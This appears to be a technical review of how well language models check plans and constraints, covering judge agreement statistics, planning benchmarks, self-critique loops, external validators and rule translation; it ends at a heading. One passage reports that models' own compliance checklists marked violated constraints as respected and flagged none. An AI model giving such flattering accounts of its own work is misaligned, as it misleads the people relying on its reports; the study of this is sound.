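*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) compares a model's verdicts on individual constraints with those of code and of people. The plans are research proposals that seven models wrote from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a spending cap or a minimum sample size. In some runs, the user repeatedly asked for changes, for example to make the proposal more novel. A second model then judged each constraint as satisfied, stretched or violated. This judge was Claude Opus 4.6 for most proposals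 and GPT-5.4 for those by Claude Sonnet.

The judge marked resource limits, the type closest to a budget, as stretched or violated in 19.8% of checks. The rate was 9.6% for limits on counts or scope, 2.8% for limits on duration and 2.5% for prohibitions. Each rate depends on both how often the writers broke that kind of constraint and how often the judge noticed, so a type whose violations the judge often missed would seem to be broken less often than it was.

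The 19.8% is also based on only seven different constraints, and a language model assigned the types. The low rate for durations suggests that a number alone doesn't make a constraint hard to satisfy. Durations may be easier than costs because a proposal can state its length once, while its cost adds up over many items, but the study did not test this explanation.

Kruthof also wrote programs to check the constraints that contain numbers. The programs and the judge agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 verdicts, which sounds excellent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.16. It is defined as

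κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each side gave its verdicts at random, but with its actual frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: stretched or violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program: satisfied** | 2,861 | 105 | 2,966 |
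| **Program: not satisfied** | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| **Total** | 2,865 | 116 | 2,981 |

The judge and the program both call nearly every constraint satisfied, so chance alone would produce 95.6% agreement. The judge's 96.3% is only slightly higher. A judge that called every constraint satisfied would agree with the program 99.5% of the time, but it would find no violations and its kappa would be 0.

If the programs were always right, the judge would have caught 11 of 15 violations, but only 11 of its 116 objections would have been justified. This comparison is probably too harsh on the judge, because "stretched" covers borderline cases that a program may pass. When Kruthof counted only clear violations, agreement rose to 99.4% and kappa to 0.37.

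Raw agreement can be misleading, as the budget results show. Budgets had the lowest agreement of any constraint type the programs checked, at 89.6%, but their kappa of 0.61 was the highest, which suggests the judge did best on them. Breaches were more common for budgets, so chance agreement was only about 73%. Both results are imprecise because they come from just five constraints and 77 verdicts.

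The comparison with human raters comes closest to measuring a detection rate. The raters and the judge both assessed 486 items, each a constraint in a particular proposal. The raters marked 27 as violated. The judge marked none of these as violated and 21 as satisfied, so it flagged any problem in only 6 (22%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%.

Kruthof also compares human ratings of whole proposals with scores from a judge that read the complete conversation. Raters found at least one violation in 30 of 109 proposals. The judge's scores flagged 5 of these (17%) and 2 of the 79 proposals that the raters had cleared. The judge was very lenient, but the human verdicts are not entirely reliable either. On one set of 55 proposals, one rater found 31 violations and another found 86.

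Part of the gap may come from a checklist that the judge saw and the raters did not. The writing model ended its proposals with this checklist, which marked whether each constraint had been respected, and these claims may have influenced the judge.

The checklists were useless as self-critique. In five models' runs where users demanded changes, the judge found 282 constraints stretched or violated. The writing model's own checklist included 229 of these, marked 223 as respected and flagged none. It also flagged none of the 4,052 constraints that the judge considered satisfied, as a critic that accepts everything would. The models had not forgotten the constraints, since they could restate them almost perfectly when asked. However, they wrote the checklist as part of the proposal, and a separate prompt for a careful check might have worked better.

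A violation rate from a single model judge also depends partly on how strict that judge is. In the runs where the user demanded changes, the Opus 4.6 judge found that 7.9% of GPT-5.4's proposals did not fully respect every constraint, while GPT-5.4 as the judge found 42.1%.

### What a critic must do to check a budget

To check a budget, a critic has to find every cost, multiply each by the right quantity, add the results and compare the total with the limit. A sample trip that Zhang and colleagues print shows why this is harder than it sounds. Three people travel from Hefei to Nanjing for two days and one night. The timetable lists train fares, meals and tickets per person, the hotel per room, and taxis per vehicle:

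| Item | Calculation | Cost in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | (67 + 67) × 3 people | 402 |
| Taxis | 31 + 29 + 22 + 21 + 21 + 29 + 58 | 211 |
| Hotel | 441 × 2 rooms × 1 night | 882 |
| Meals | (99 + 294 + 53) × 3 people | 1,338 |
| Tickets | 30 × 3 people | 90 |
| **Total** | | **2,923** |

Suppose the limit is 2,900 yuan, so that the trip is 23 yuan too expensive. These are some of the ways in which a critic could get the wrong total:

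| Operation | Possible mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find every cost | Misses the last taxi | 2,865 |
| Multiply | Adds the listed prices as they stand | 1,262 |
| Multiply | Charges each person separately for the taxis | 3,345 |
| Multiply | Pays for three rooms instead of two | 3,364 |
| Add | Leaves the tickets out of the final sum | 2,833 |
| Compare | Treats the limit as an amount per person | 974 per person |

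If the critic left out a taxi or the tickets, forgot to multiply, or misread the limit, it would wrongly accept the trip. The two mistakes that raise the total would still lead it to reject the trip, but for the wrong reason. If the limit were 3,000 yuan, those two mistakes would make it reject a trip that was within budget. Omissions can only lower the total, so a critic that skims will tend to accept plans that are over budget.

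The size of a budget breach also affects how hard it is to detect. With a limit of 2,000 yuan, leaving a taxi or the tickets out of the total would no longer change the verdict. A detection rate for budget breaches therefore means little unless we know how far over the limit the plans were.

A critic that records prices and quantities also has to calculate the total itself. These itineraries end with a budget summary, and a critic that only compares the printed total with the limit will miss any mistake in the sum.

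A checker with a perfect ledger will still miss a price that the plan states incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes retrieve the correct price, such as 100 yuan, and then write 150 in the itinerary. To catch this error, a checker needs the original data, just as *Iti-Validator* (2025) needs real flight durations to find impossible travel times.

Finally, the critic and the program that grades it must count the same expenses towards the budget. The published outline of the budget check in *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds up transport, hotels and tickets, but not meals, and accepts totals of up to 1.5 times the limit. By that rule, the Nanjing trip costs 1,585 yuan and would pass with a limit as low as 1,057. A critic that added up the full 2,923 yuan and rejected the trip would be right about the cost, but the benchmark would record a false rejection.

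## What larger models and reasoning models catch

The most detailed results on which faults a critic detects are for GPT-4. Newer critics make fewer errors, but it is much less clear which faults they catch that older ones miss. Most studies compare how well models write plans, or how well they perform in loops where one model both writes and checks. The few that compare models only as critics combine step errors and goal failures in a single score.

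### Two critics on the same plans

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025), the same plans from PlanBench's verification task. GPT-4o answers without a separate reasoning phase. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, but the researchers set its reasoning effort to low. They also simplified the task so that the models only had to call each plan valid or invalid, without naming the fault.

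The paper reports accuracy, the share of accepted plans that are valid, and the share of valid plans that the critic accepts. These figures imply the following error rates:

| Critic | Correct verdicts | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 2.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-5's accuracy was 19 points higher than GPT-4o's, and nearly all of the improvement came from accepting valid plans that GPT-4o had wrongly rejected. Both models detected almost all the invalid plans (97.1% for GPT-4o and 99.5% for GPT-5). These percentages are consistent with a set of about 490 plans, 208 of them invalid. GPT-4o would then have accepted six invalid plans and GPT-5 one, a difference that could be due to chance.

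This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is hardly better at finding faults. GPT-4o also rejected nearly a third of the valid plans, so part of its high detection rate may come from strictness. Signal detection theory has a measure for comparing critics of unequal strictness. It assumes that the critic in effect gives each plan a score for how faulty it looks and rejects every plan above some threshold. If the scores of valid and invalid plans form two bell curves of the same width, the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is

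d′ = z(D) − z(F)

Here D is the detection rate, F is the false rejection rate, and z converts a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve. The formula gives a d′ of about 2.4 for GPT-4o and 5.3 for GPT-5. If both critics rejected 5% of valid plans, GPT-4o would detect about 77% of the invalid ones and GPT-5 nearly all of them, a gap of more than 20 points, although their measured detection rates differ by only two. These estimates are rough because the shape of the curves is an assumption and GPT-5 made too few errors to estimate its d′ precisely.

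Ramani and colleagues don't separate the invalid plans by kind of fault. If GPT-5 accepted only about one invalid plan in total, it can't have overlooked many impossible actions or unmet goals, so the set is too easy to show which kind is harder for it to catch. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-5 rejected plans for the right reasons, something GPT-4 usually failed to do.

### Single actions and whole plans

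*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) makes a wider comparison, testing 22 language models and two versions of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on seven tasks in 13 planning domains. Two of the tasks are close to a critic's work. In applicability, the model reads a full description of the situation and decides whether an action is possible. In validation, it reads the starting situation, the goal and a sequence of actions, and judges the sequence, so it must work out each later state itself.

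Both tasks come as yes/no questions, where guessing scores 50%, and as questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%. The four options in validation are the same every time:

- the sequence contains a malformed action, such as boarding a car onto an aeroplane in a domain about ferries;
- every action is well formed, but one is impossible when its turn comes;
- every action is possible, but the sequence misses the goal;
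- the sequence is a working plan.

Each yes/no question covers one property: whether the sequence is well formed, whether it can run, or whether it is a plan. The scores below are percentages. The Llama models are Meta's open models, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Single action, yes/no | Validation, yes/no | Single action, four options | Validation, four options |
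|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 60.0 | 56.9 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.1 | 66.2 | 84.3 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.4 | 77.2 | 86.9 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.8 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.9 | 61.5 | 89.2 | 53.8 |
| o1-mini | 90.8 | 81.5 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| o1-preview | 93.1 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

(The paper's introduction gives GPT-4o an average of 78.4% on the four-option questions and 52.5% on validation. According to its tables, the first figure averages both formats, and the second belongs to a different task, deciding whether an action could ever become possible.)

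Each score rests on about 130 questions, so a score near 50% could be off by almost nine points either way. Even so, every model in the table does worse on validation than on questions about single actions, and the gap is often very large. GPT-4o nearly always correctly answers whether an action is possible in a given situation, but it does little better than guessing on the yes/no validation questions.

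The three Llama 3.1 models give the cleanest comparison of sizes because they belong to one generation. On the four-option questions, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 27 points for single actions and 9 for validation, while going from 70 to 405 billion added 3 and 16. The gains came in the same order on the yes/no questions. Single-action skill was close to its limit before validation improved much, which makes sense because even a small error rate per action adds up over a sequence.

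However, Llama 3 70B, from the previous generation, scored 78.6% and 56.6% on the two forms of validation, well above its successor of the same size and close to the 405B model. Differences in training, or luck with 130 questions, can evidently matter as much as a sixfold difference in size.

### What o1's reasoning added

The effect of reasoning depends heavily on question format. On yes/no questions, the gap between single-action and validation tasks was 35 points for GPT-4o and 3 for o1-preview. On four-option questions, it was 35 points for GPT-4o and 32 for o1-preview. Kokel and colleagues conclude that, over all seven tasks, o1 improved on multiple-choice questions but not on yes/no questions. For validation alone, however, their tables show that o1-preview beat the best of the other 22 models by 11 points on yes/no questions and by almost nothing on four-option questions.

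One possible reason is that the four-option question tests whether a model can identify why a sequence fails as well as whether it fails. A model may correctly reject a sequence but confuse a malformed action with an impossible one. If it always identified working plans and plans that miss the goal, but guessed between the other two options, it would score 75%. The main tables combine the results for all four options, so we can't tell whether o1 made this mistake or missed some kinds of fault altogether.

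The comparison also gave o1 an advantage because the other models could write at most 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, while o1 had no such limit. o1-preview used about 5,700 tokens on an average multiple-choice question. A check that writes out the state after every action may not fit into 1,024 tokens, so part of o1's lead may come from being allowed to write more rather than from greater skill. The limit would lower the other models' scores most in validation.

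The prompt also affected the scores. Those in the table come from prompts with two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. When both were removed, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 77.2% to 84.5% on yes/no validation. o1-preview scored 88.5% under the same conditions, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's 61.5% therefore understates what the best models without a reasoning phase could do at the time.

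A small model can also improve greatly with training. Kokel and colleagues trained Granite 8B, an IBM model, on the seven tasks in eight of the domains and kept five domains aside:

| Validation | Before training | After training | Best of the untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains, yes/no | 45.0% | 100% | 78.8% |
| Training domains, four options | 38.5% | 87.5% | 57.8% |
| New domains, yes/no | 46.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
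| New domains, four options | 26.0% | 54.0% | 71.2% |

In new domains, the trained model came close to the best large model on yes/no questions but was well behind it at identifying the kind of fault. The way the benchmark creates step errors may also have raised the trained model's scores. The program replaces an action with an impossible one and removes everything after it, so the impossible action always comes last. A model trained on these sequences could learn to check only the last action, and would then miss earlier errors in ordinary plans.

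### Open-ended questions

Answer options in a test can make a fault easier to spot than in practice, where nobody supplies them. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removes the options and requires models to produce the answers themselves. It also adds a task in which the model names the next action towards the goal.

With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%. *ACPBench Hard* reports that they fail at even the most basic skill, identifying which actions are possible in a given situation. This is compatible with GPT-4o's 96.9% on single actions, because testing one named action takes only a few precondition checks. Listing every possible action requires checking each candidate, and one omission makes the list wrong.

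A critic only needs to test the actions in the plan, so these low scores are weak evidence about how well models check plans. They matter more for repair, because a writer replacing an impossible action must identify other actions that are possible at that point.

### Why gains in a loop don't measure the critic

In DeepMind's self-critique experiments, Bohnet and colleagues also compared several models by running their action-by-action loop with each one on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The last column shows the net gain in solved problems as a share of those initially unsolved.

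| Model | First plan | After the loop | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 64.2% | 21.4 points | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 89.5% | 21.5 points | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 85.5% | 35.7 points | 71% |

Gemma-2 27B, a smaller open model from Google, didn't improve on Blocksworld and improved only modestly on Logistics. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that larger and more capable models are better at improving their own work.

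That may be right, but the figures don't show that the larger models are better critics. GPT-4o and Claude gained the same number of points, but Claude removed a much larger share of its failures. Neither number measures the critic alone, because a problem moves from unsolved to solved only if the critic rejects the bad plan, the writer produces a good one, and the critic accepts it.

Two very different combinations of writer and critic could produce GPT-4o's final score of 64.2%. In the first, the critic never errs, but the writer repairs only 4.6% of rejected plans in each of the ten rounds. In the second, each new plan is as likely to be valid as the first (42.8%), and the critic accepts 42% of invalid plans but never rejects a valid one. A better critic would let the loop solve almost every problem in the second case but would not help in the first.

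Gemma's lack of improvement is just as ambiguous. Its critic may have accepted nearly everything, or its writer may have been unable to use the critiques.

Running the same loop with VAL as the critic, as DeepMind did for Gemini, separates a model's skill at planning from its skill at checking plans. Bohnet and colleagues give no such result for GPT-4o or Claude. Having those two models judge each other's plans would be another way to separate the skills.

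### A critic for an agent that acts

In all these tests the critic sees a complete plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (October 2026) also tested critics that judge one action at a time while an agent carries out the task. They ran 1,800 episodes. In each, one model used one method to attempt one of 50 tasks, and a validator checked every action. The four models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None was a reasoning model or among the strongest of 2026.

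In 600 of the episodes, the model acted as an agent in a simulated world. It could look up the current state, take an action, or declare that it had finished. An impossible action ended the episode. The plain agent wrote brief reasoning before each action. In another version, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it. If the review rejected the action, the agent received the reason and tried again.

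| Model | Solved, plain agent | Solved, with critic | No impossible action, plain agent | No impossible action, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.5% | 0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% |

The critic didn't raise the number of solved tasks for any model. With only 40 solvable tasks, a difference had to reach about 22 points to count as reliable, so a small benefit or harm is still possible. There is no sign that the stronger model in each family was the better critic. GPT-4o mini had the largest increase in episodes without an impossible action, and GPT-4o had the only decrease.

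With the critic, agents still took an impossible action in 105 of the 160 episodes on solvable tasks across the four models, compared with 107 for the plain agent. The critic had approved every impossible action taken, but its false acceptance rate can't be calculated from these counts because the paper doesn't report how many impossible actions it stopped. Each rejected proposal used up one of the agent's permitted calls, so 15% of episodes ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for the plain agent. The critic also increased token use by about 80%.

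These results look much worse than DeepMind's, probably partly because the agent's critic had less information. DeepMind's critic had the rules, the starting state and the whole plan, with instructions to write out every new state. The agent's critic had only the record of the episode so far and couldn't look anything up. After each action, the simulated world returned an acknowledgement but no description of the new state, and with the critic in place, the agents looked up the state before only 6.7% of their actions. The critic, like the agent, therefore often had to work out the current state from past actions.

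### Recognising that no plan exists

Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck in a package's destination city. A model judging such a task has to rule out every possible plan, which is an extreme form of whole-plan judgment.

The models recognised that the task was impossible in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). GPT-4o did so in 14 of its 90 episodes and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 13, compared with four for GPT-4o mini and one for Flash-Lite. The two stronger models still missed about 85% of the cases. Of the 22 successes in which a model had written a complete plan or declared the task impossible, 13 came from a single task where the robot could never pick up a ball. The agents with a critic recognised no impossible tasks in 40 episodes.

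In 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks, models made the opposite error, declaring the task impossible, only once. They seem to attempt a plan by default, and little prompts a critic that assesses one action at a time to check whether the goal is achievable.

Reasoning models can also fail to recognise that a problem is unsolvable. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. That is better than the models they tested did on different tasks, but far below o1-preview's 90% score on yes/no validation.

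### How capable critics go wrong

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives some idea of which errors strong, more recent models still make as critics, although it covers computer programs and logic puzzles rather than plans. A strong model proposes an answer, the same model separately acts as a critic that agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. The strong models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

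When the critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong answers rather than inventing objections, especially on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. Elasky and colleagues found that critics erred on these puzzles mostly because they adopted the proposer's framing of the problem, and on programs mostly because they took shortcuts.

A plan critic could fail in the same way. If the plan's writer misreads a group's budget as an amount per person, a critic that adopts this reading can add up every price correctly and still accept a trip that is over budget. Having the critic list the constraints from the original request before it reads the plan might help, but the study didn't test this.

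Elasky and colleagues also found that a critic's argument helped a weak model only when the critic was better than that model at telling right answers from wrong ones. They tested five pairs of strong and weak models. In the three pairs where the critic was better, adding its argument improved the weak model's verdicts and lowered its false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairs, the argument didn't help.

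In those two pairs the weak models also did less of their own checking when they had a critique to read. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B worked through the answer itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without the critic, but in only 16 to 31% with it. In the rest, it mostly summarised the critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that adding a second checker may help little if it can simply repeat the first one's judgment.

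### Measuring gains by kind of fault

Weak evidence suggests that greater capability helps more with checking whole plans than with checking single steps. The Llama results on ACPBench fit this, at least for the largest increase in size. So do Rahmani and colleagues' tests on wikiHow instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, their best model at restoring the order of the steps, beat Llama 3.1 8B by 47 points on that task but by only 18.5 on finding a replaced step. However, Llama did much worse at restoring the order than at finding the replaced step, so there was more room for improvement.

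A direct test would give several critics the same matched sets of plans, built like the earlier example with the truck and two packages. If D is a detection rate, the quantity of interest for a weaker and a stronger critic is

(D_strong,whole − D_weak,whole) − (D_strong,step − D_weak,step)

A positive value would mean that the stronger critic's advantage is larger for whole-plan failures.

The critics also have to be equally strict. The experimenter could set each one to reject, say, 5% of a separate group of valid plans. This requires a graded answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The critic could give the probability that a plan is valid, or the experimenter could run each check ten times and count the rejections.

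Even then, a stronger critic can improve little on faults that the weaker critic already catches. On GPT-4's published Blocksworld figures, for example, a perfect critic could gain only 2 points on goal failures but 30 on step errors, so the gain would look specific to steps. The test should therefore use faults hard enough that the weaker critic catches only about half of each kind.

The plans also have to be hard enough for the stronger critic. If GPT-5 misses only about one invalid plan in 200, PlanBench's plans no longer are. Longer plans and more objects would both make the task harder, but a test should vary them separately, because always increasing both together couldn't show which one caused a critic's errors. When Sarrof and colleagues varied them separately with small networks, accuracy in the bag domain with redundant actions fell as either one increased.

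The comparison also needs roughly 200 plans of each kind to measure the difference to within ten percentage points, assuming the two critics disagree on about 30% of the faulty plans.

ACPBench is close to this design because many models answered the same validation questions and the correct option identifies the kind of fault. Separate scores for each option would already be informative, but with only about 33 questions per option, those scores could be off by as much as 17 points. Kokel and colleagues generate the questions automatically, so a larger set would take little work to make. The larger set would need impossible actions in the middle of sequences as well as at the end. It would also need budgets and ordering rules, because the only whole-plan failure in the current questions is a missed goal.

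## External validators and what they guarantee

A loop with a sound validator accepts only plans that satisfy the rules. When VAL replaced GPT-4 as the critic in the 2023 Blocksworld loop by Valmeekam and colleagues, the number of problems solved rose from 55 to 88 out of 100. The critics accepted similar numbers of plans, 92 for GPT-4 and 88 for VAL, but 38 of GPT-4's would have failed and none of VAL's would.

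This follows from the earlier formula for V, the valid share of accepted plans, because V is 1 when the false acceptance rate is zero, however weak the writer is. The 12 problems left unsolved with VAL also ended more safely, because the user knew the loop had found no valid plan. The loop with VAL needed 4.18 rounds per problem instead of 3.48.

### Reliable stopping and useful feedback

VAL stops the loop at the right moment and gives the model writing the plan accurate explanations. Stechly and colleagues separated these two effects by varying how much feedback GPT-4 received from a sound validator. In one version, GPT-4 received no feedback, and the researchers repeated the original prompt until the validator accepted an answer. For comparison, they also collected 15 answers without a validator and took the most common one.

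The table shows how many of 100 problems each method solved. The loops with feedback ran for up to 15 rounds.

| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 40 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-4 as critic | 55 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 42 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Validator, same prompt up to 15 times | 68 | 9 | 40 | 28 |
| Validator, same prompt up to 25 times | 72 | 14 | 44 | 42 |
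| Validator, "wrong" as the only feedback | 60 | 10 | 38 | 36 |
| Validator, first error explained | 87 | 8 | 37 | 38 |
| Validator, all errors explained | 83 | 6 | 34 | – |

The third and fourth rows both allow 15 answers to the same prompt but differ in how the final one is chosen. In Blocksworld, taking the most common answer solved only two more problems than taking the first, while using VAL to choose solved 28 more. Extra tries therefore help little without a way to recognise a correct plan. Adding feedback that explained the first error raised the gain to 47. By this measure, about 60% of the gain came from repeated tries with reliable stopping and 40% from the feedback.

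In the other three domains, repeated sampling did about as well as feedback. Sampling was 8 to 10 points behind in the Game of 24 after 15 tries, but it caught up by 25. It also takes less compute per try, because a prompt with feedback contains every earlier failure. Over 15 rounds, the feedback prompts include 105 old plans in total, counting repeats.

In Blocksworld, the amount of detail in the feedback seems to matter, although both papers conclude that it matters little. The gap between 60 and 87 is far too large for chance. The smaller test by Valmeekam and colleagues, on 50 problems, found a difference in the same direction. GPT-4 solved 74% when told only that a plan was wrong and 86% with either kind of explanation, though chance could account for that difference.

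Explanations may help because GPT-4 repeats its mistakes on some problems. Fifteen tries left 32 in 100 problems unsolved, and allowing 25 tries solved only four more. If every try had a 40% chance of success on every problem, 15 tries would leave fewer than one in 2,000 unsolved. First-error feedback solved at least 15 problems that 25 tries without feedback did not.

Newer work shows that the timing of feedback also matters. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) ran code checks on Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, as it worked on its answer. On a task about following a path through a maze, the feedback raised the probability of a correct answer by 33 points, and most of the gain came from the first correction. With the same validators and up to four attempts, the model solved 97.9% of the mazes when it was checked during its reasoning and 88.8% when only its final answers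 were checked. An early correction presumably stops the model from building on a mistake.

### LLM-Modulo: several critics that must all approve

Kambhampati and colleagues turned these findings into a general proposal in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In an LLM-Modulo system, the language model suggests plans and supplies approximate knowledge, while external verifiers determine whether a plan is correct.

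Few practical tasks have a single validator like VAL, so Stechly and colleagues expect real systems to use many partial critics and treat a plan as verified when the critics agree. For a trip, one critic might add up the costs while another checks each visit against the opening hours.

If each critic is sound for its own rule, an accepted plan obeys every rule that has a critic. Unlike the voting schemes discussed earlier, where several checks look for the same faults, each critic here checks a different rule. If one of ten critics misses budget violations, the other nine cannot compensate, even if they are perfect. False rejections also accumulate. If ten critics each wrongly reject 2% of valid plans, independently, together they reject about 18% of them.

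Two papers tested planning with external critics on 180 requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark, with all the necessary travel information in the prompt. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) reports that without critics, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 4.4% of the requests and GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the best of several prompting methods, on 0.6%. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), ten rounds with critics raised GPT-4o's success rate by 15.56 percentage points (28 more correct trips) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 20.56 (37 more).

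The second paper also compares LLM-Modulo with two prompting methods. Chain of thought solved 2.2% of the requests, ReAct (which alternates reasoning with actions) solved none, and LLM-Modulo solved 15%. Even if the validator rejects every bad itinerary, the language model still has to propose a good one. Newer travel benchmarks show that models have become much better at writing plans since 2024, so loops that pair them with validators should solve more requests.

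### From a sentence to a check

VAL works only if someone has written the domain in PDDL, and nobody does that for a family holiday. Coded travel critics likewise require a programmer who knows the rules in advance. When a user states a new rule in ordinary language, a language model can translate it, but this adds steps that have no guarantee:

1. The user puts an intention into a sentence.
2. A model turns the sentence into a formula or a piece of code.
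3. A model or a parser turns the plan into the facts that the formula mentions.
4. A program evaluates the formula on those facts.

Only the last step is sound. Take the earlier rule that package 1 must arrive at the shop before package 3. Let a mean "package 1 is at the shop" and b mean "package 3 is at the shop". In Linear Temporal Logic, F means "at some point", G means "always" and U means "until". These are three possible translations:

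| Formula | What it requires | Plan that delivers 1, then 3 | Plan that delivers 3, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (¬b) U a | Package 3 stays away until package 1 is there | Accepted | Rejected |
| F a ∧ F b | Both packages arrive at some point | Accepted | Accepted |
| G(b → F a) | Whenever package 3 is there, package 1 is there then or later | Accepted | Accepted |

Only the first formula expresses the rule. The third looks plausible because it mentions both packages and relates their times, but it allows the order that the user wanted to forbid. A correct program will evaluate it without error and accept the wrong delivery every time. A test would reveal the mistake only if it used a plan that breaks the rule, since all three formulas accept a valid plan.

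The method that Ramani and colleagues describe has a similar gap. They express a plan's goal as F(goal), which requires the goal to hold at some point, whereas Blocksworld requires it to hold at the end. Suppose we add a fifth step to the valid plan from the earlier example, in which the arm takes orange off red again. VAL rejects the new plan, but F(goal) is still true.

The translation for the model checker could also hide step errors, because it turns each precondition into a condition on the action's effects. An impossible action then changes nothing. Suppose a plan first tries to pick up the orange block while the yellow block is on top of it, and then carries out the four correct steps. VAL rejects this plan at step 1. Unless the translation also records the failed precondition, the model checker treats the first action as having no effect and finds that the plan reaches the goal.

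### How accurately models translate plans and rules

Ramani and colleagues measured what translation does to the final verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each turned PlanBench problems and plans into input for NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that tests whether a formal system satisfies a formula. The same models also judged the plans directly, as reported earlier. The published figures imply these error rates, which leave out the cases without a verdict:

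| Method | No verdict | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0% | 2.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 34.6% | 39.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5, direct | 0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 6.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% |

With GPT-4o as translator, the system accepted 40% of the invalid plans even though a formal verification tool gave the verdicts. Its accuracy was 52%, close to chance. With GPT-5 as translator, accuracy was 95.9%, or about 89% if cases without a verdict count as failures. GPT-5 was 99.6% accurate when it judged the plans directly.

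The missing verdicts came from output that the software could not parse. A system can detect these errors and ask for another translation. A translation that parses but has the wrong meaning produces no such error. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent.

On these plans, translation made GPT-5 less accurate and about three times slower. A direct verdict has to be taken on trust, whereas a formal model can be inspected, corrected and reused, but this is an advantage only if someone does inspect the translation.

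*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that model checking becomes intractable as plans and their vocabulary grow. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion states. A simulator like VAL avoids this problem when the plan is a fixed sequence, because it computes only the states the plan passes through.

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets ordinary users write their own rules and mark each one as hard or soft. For a family trip to Venice, a hard rule might be that the children wear flotation devices in the water, and a soft rule might be that the pace is relaxed. A fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model translates the hard rules into temporal logic, and GPT-4 converts the plan for a model checker, which lists the violations. For the soft rules, GPT-4 rates the plan from one to five stars and explains the rating.

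Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.12% for translating rules and 97.4% for converting plans. Both figures measure how closely the model's text matches a human version, based on the number of characters someone would have to change, not the share of translations that are correct. A formula that lacks only the word "not" can score 95% while meaning the opposite. Lee and colleagues also caution that the human versions are not ground truth.

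Their count of errors in 36 rules is more useful. In 13 rules the model used a wrong name for a fact, in four it added unnecessary detail to a name, and in four it left out a logical connection. It made no mistakes with the temporal operators. One user wanted the cook to receive a snack during cooking. The correct formula is F(cooking_active & snack_given), but the model wrote F(snack_given), so a plan that serves the snack after the meal would pass.

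A wrong name can also change the verdict. If the checker treats an unknown name as a fact that is never true, it will reject every plan when a rule requires the event and accept every plan when a rule forbids it. Translating the plan can introduce the same problem. In one recipe, GPT-4 recorded dicing tomatoes as mixing instead of cutting, so the checker would not apply any rule about knives to that step.

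As a safeguard, the system translates each formula back into English and asks the user to approve it. This could expose the missing "during cooking" if the user compares the two sentences closely. It is less likely to help with a formula like G(b → F a), whose English version sounds much like the original rule.

### Checkers written by models

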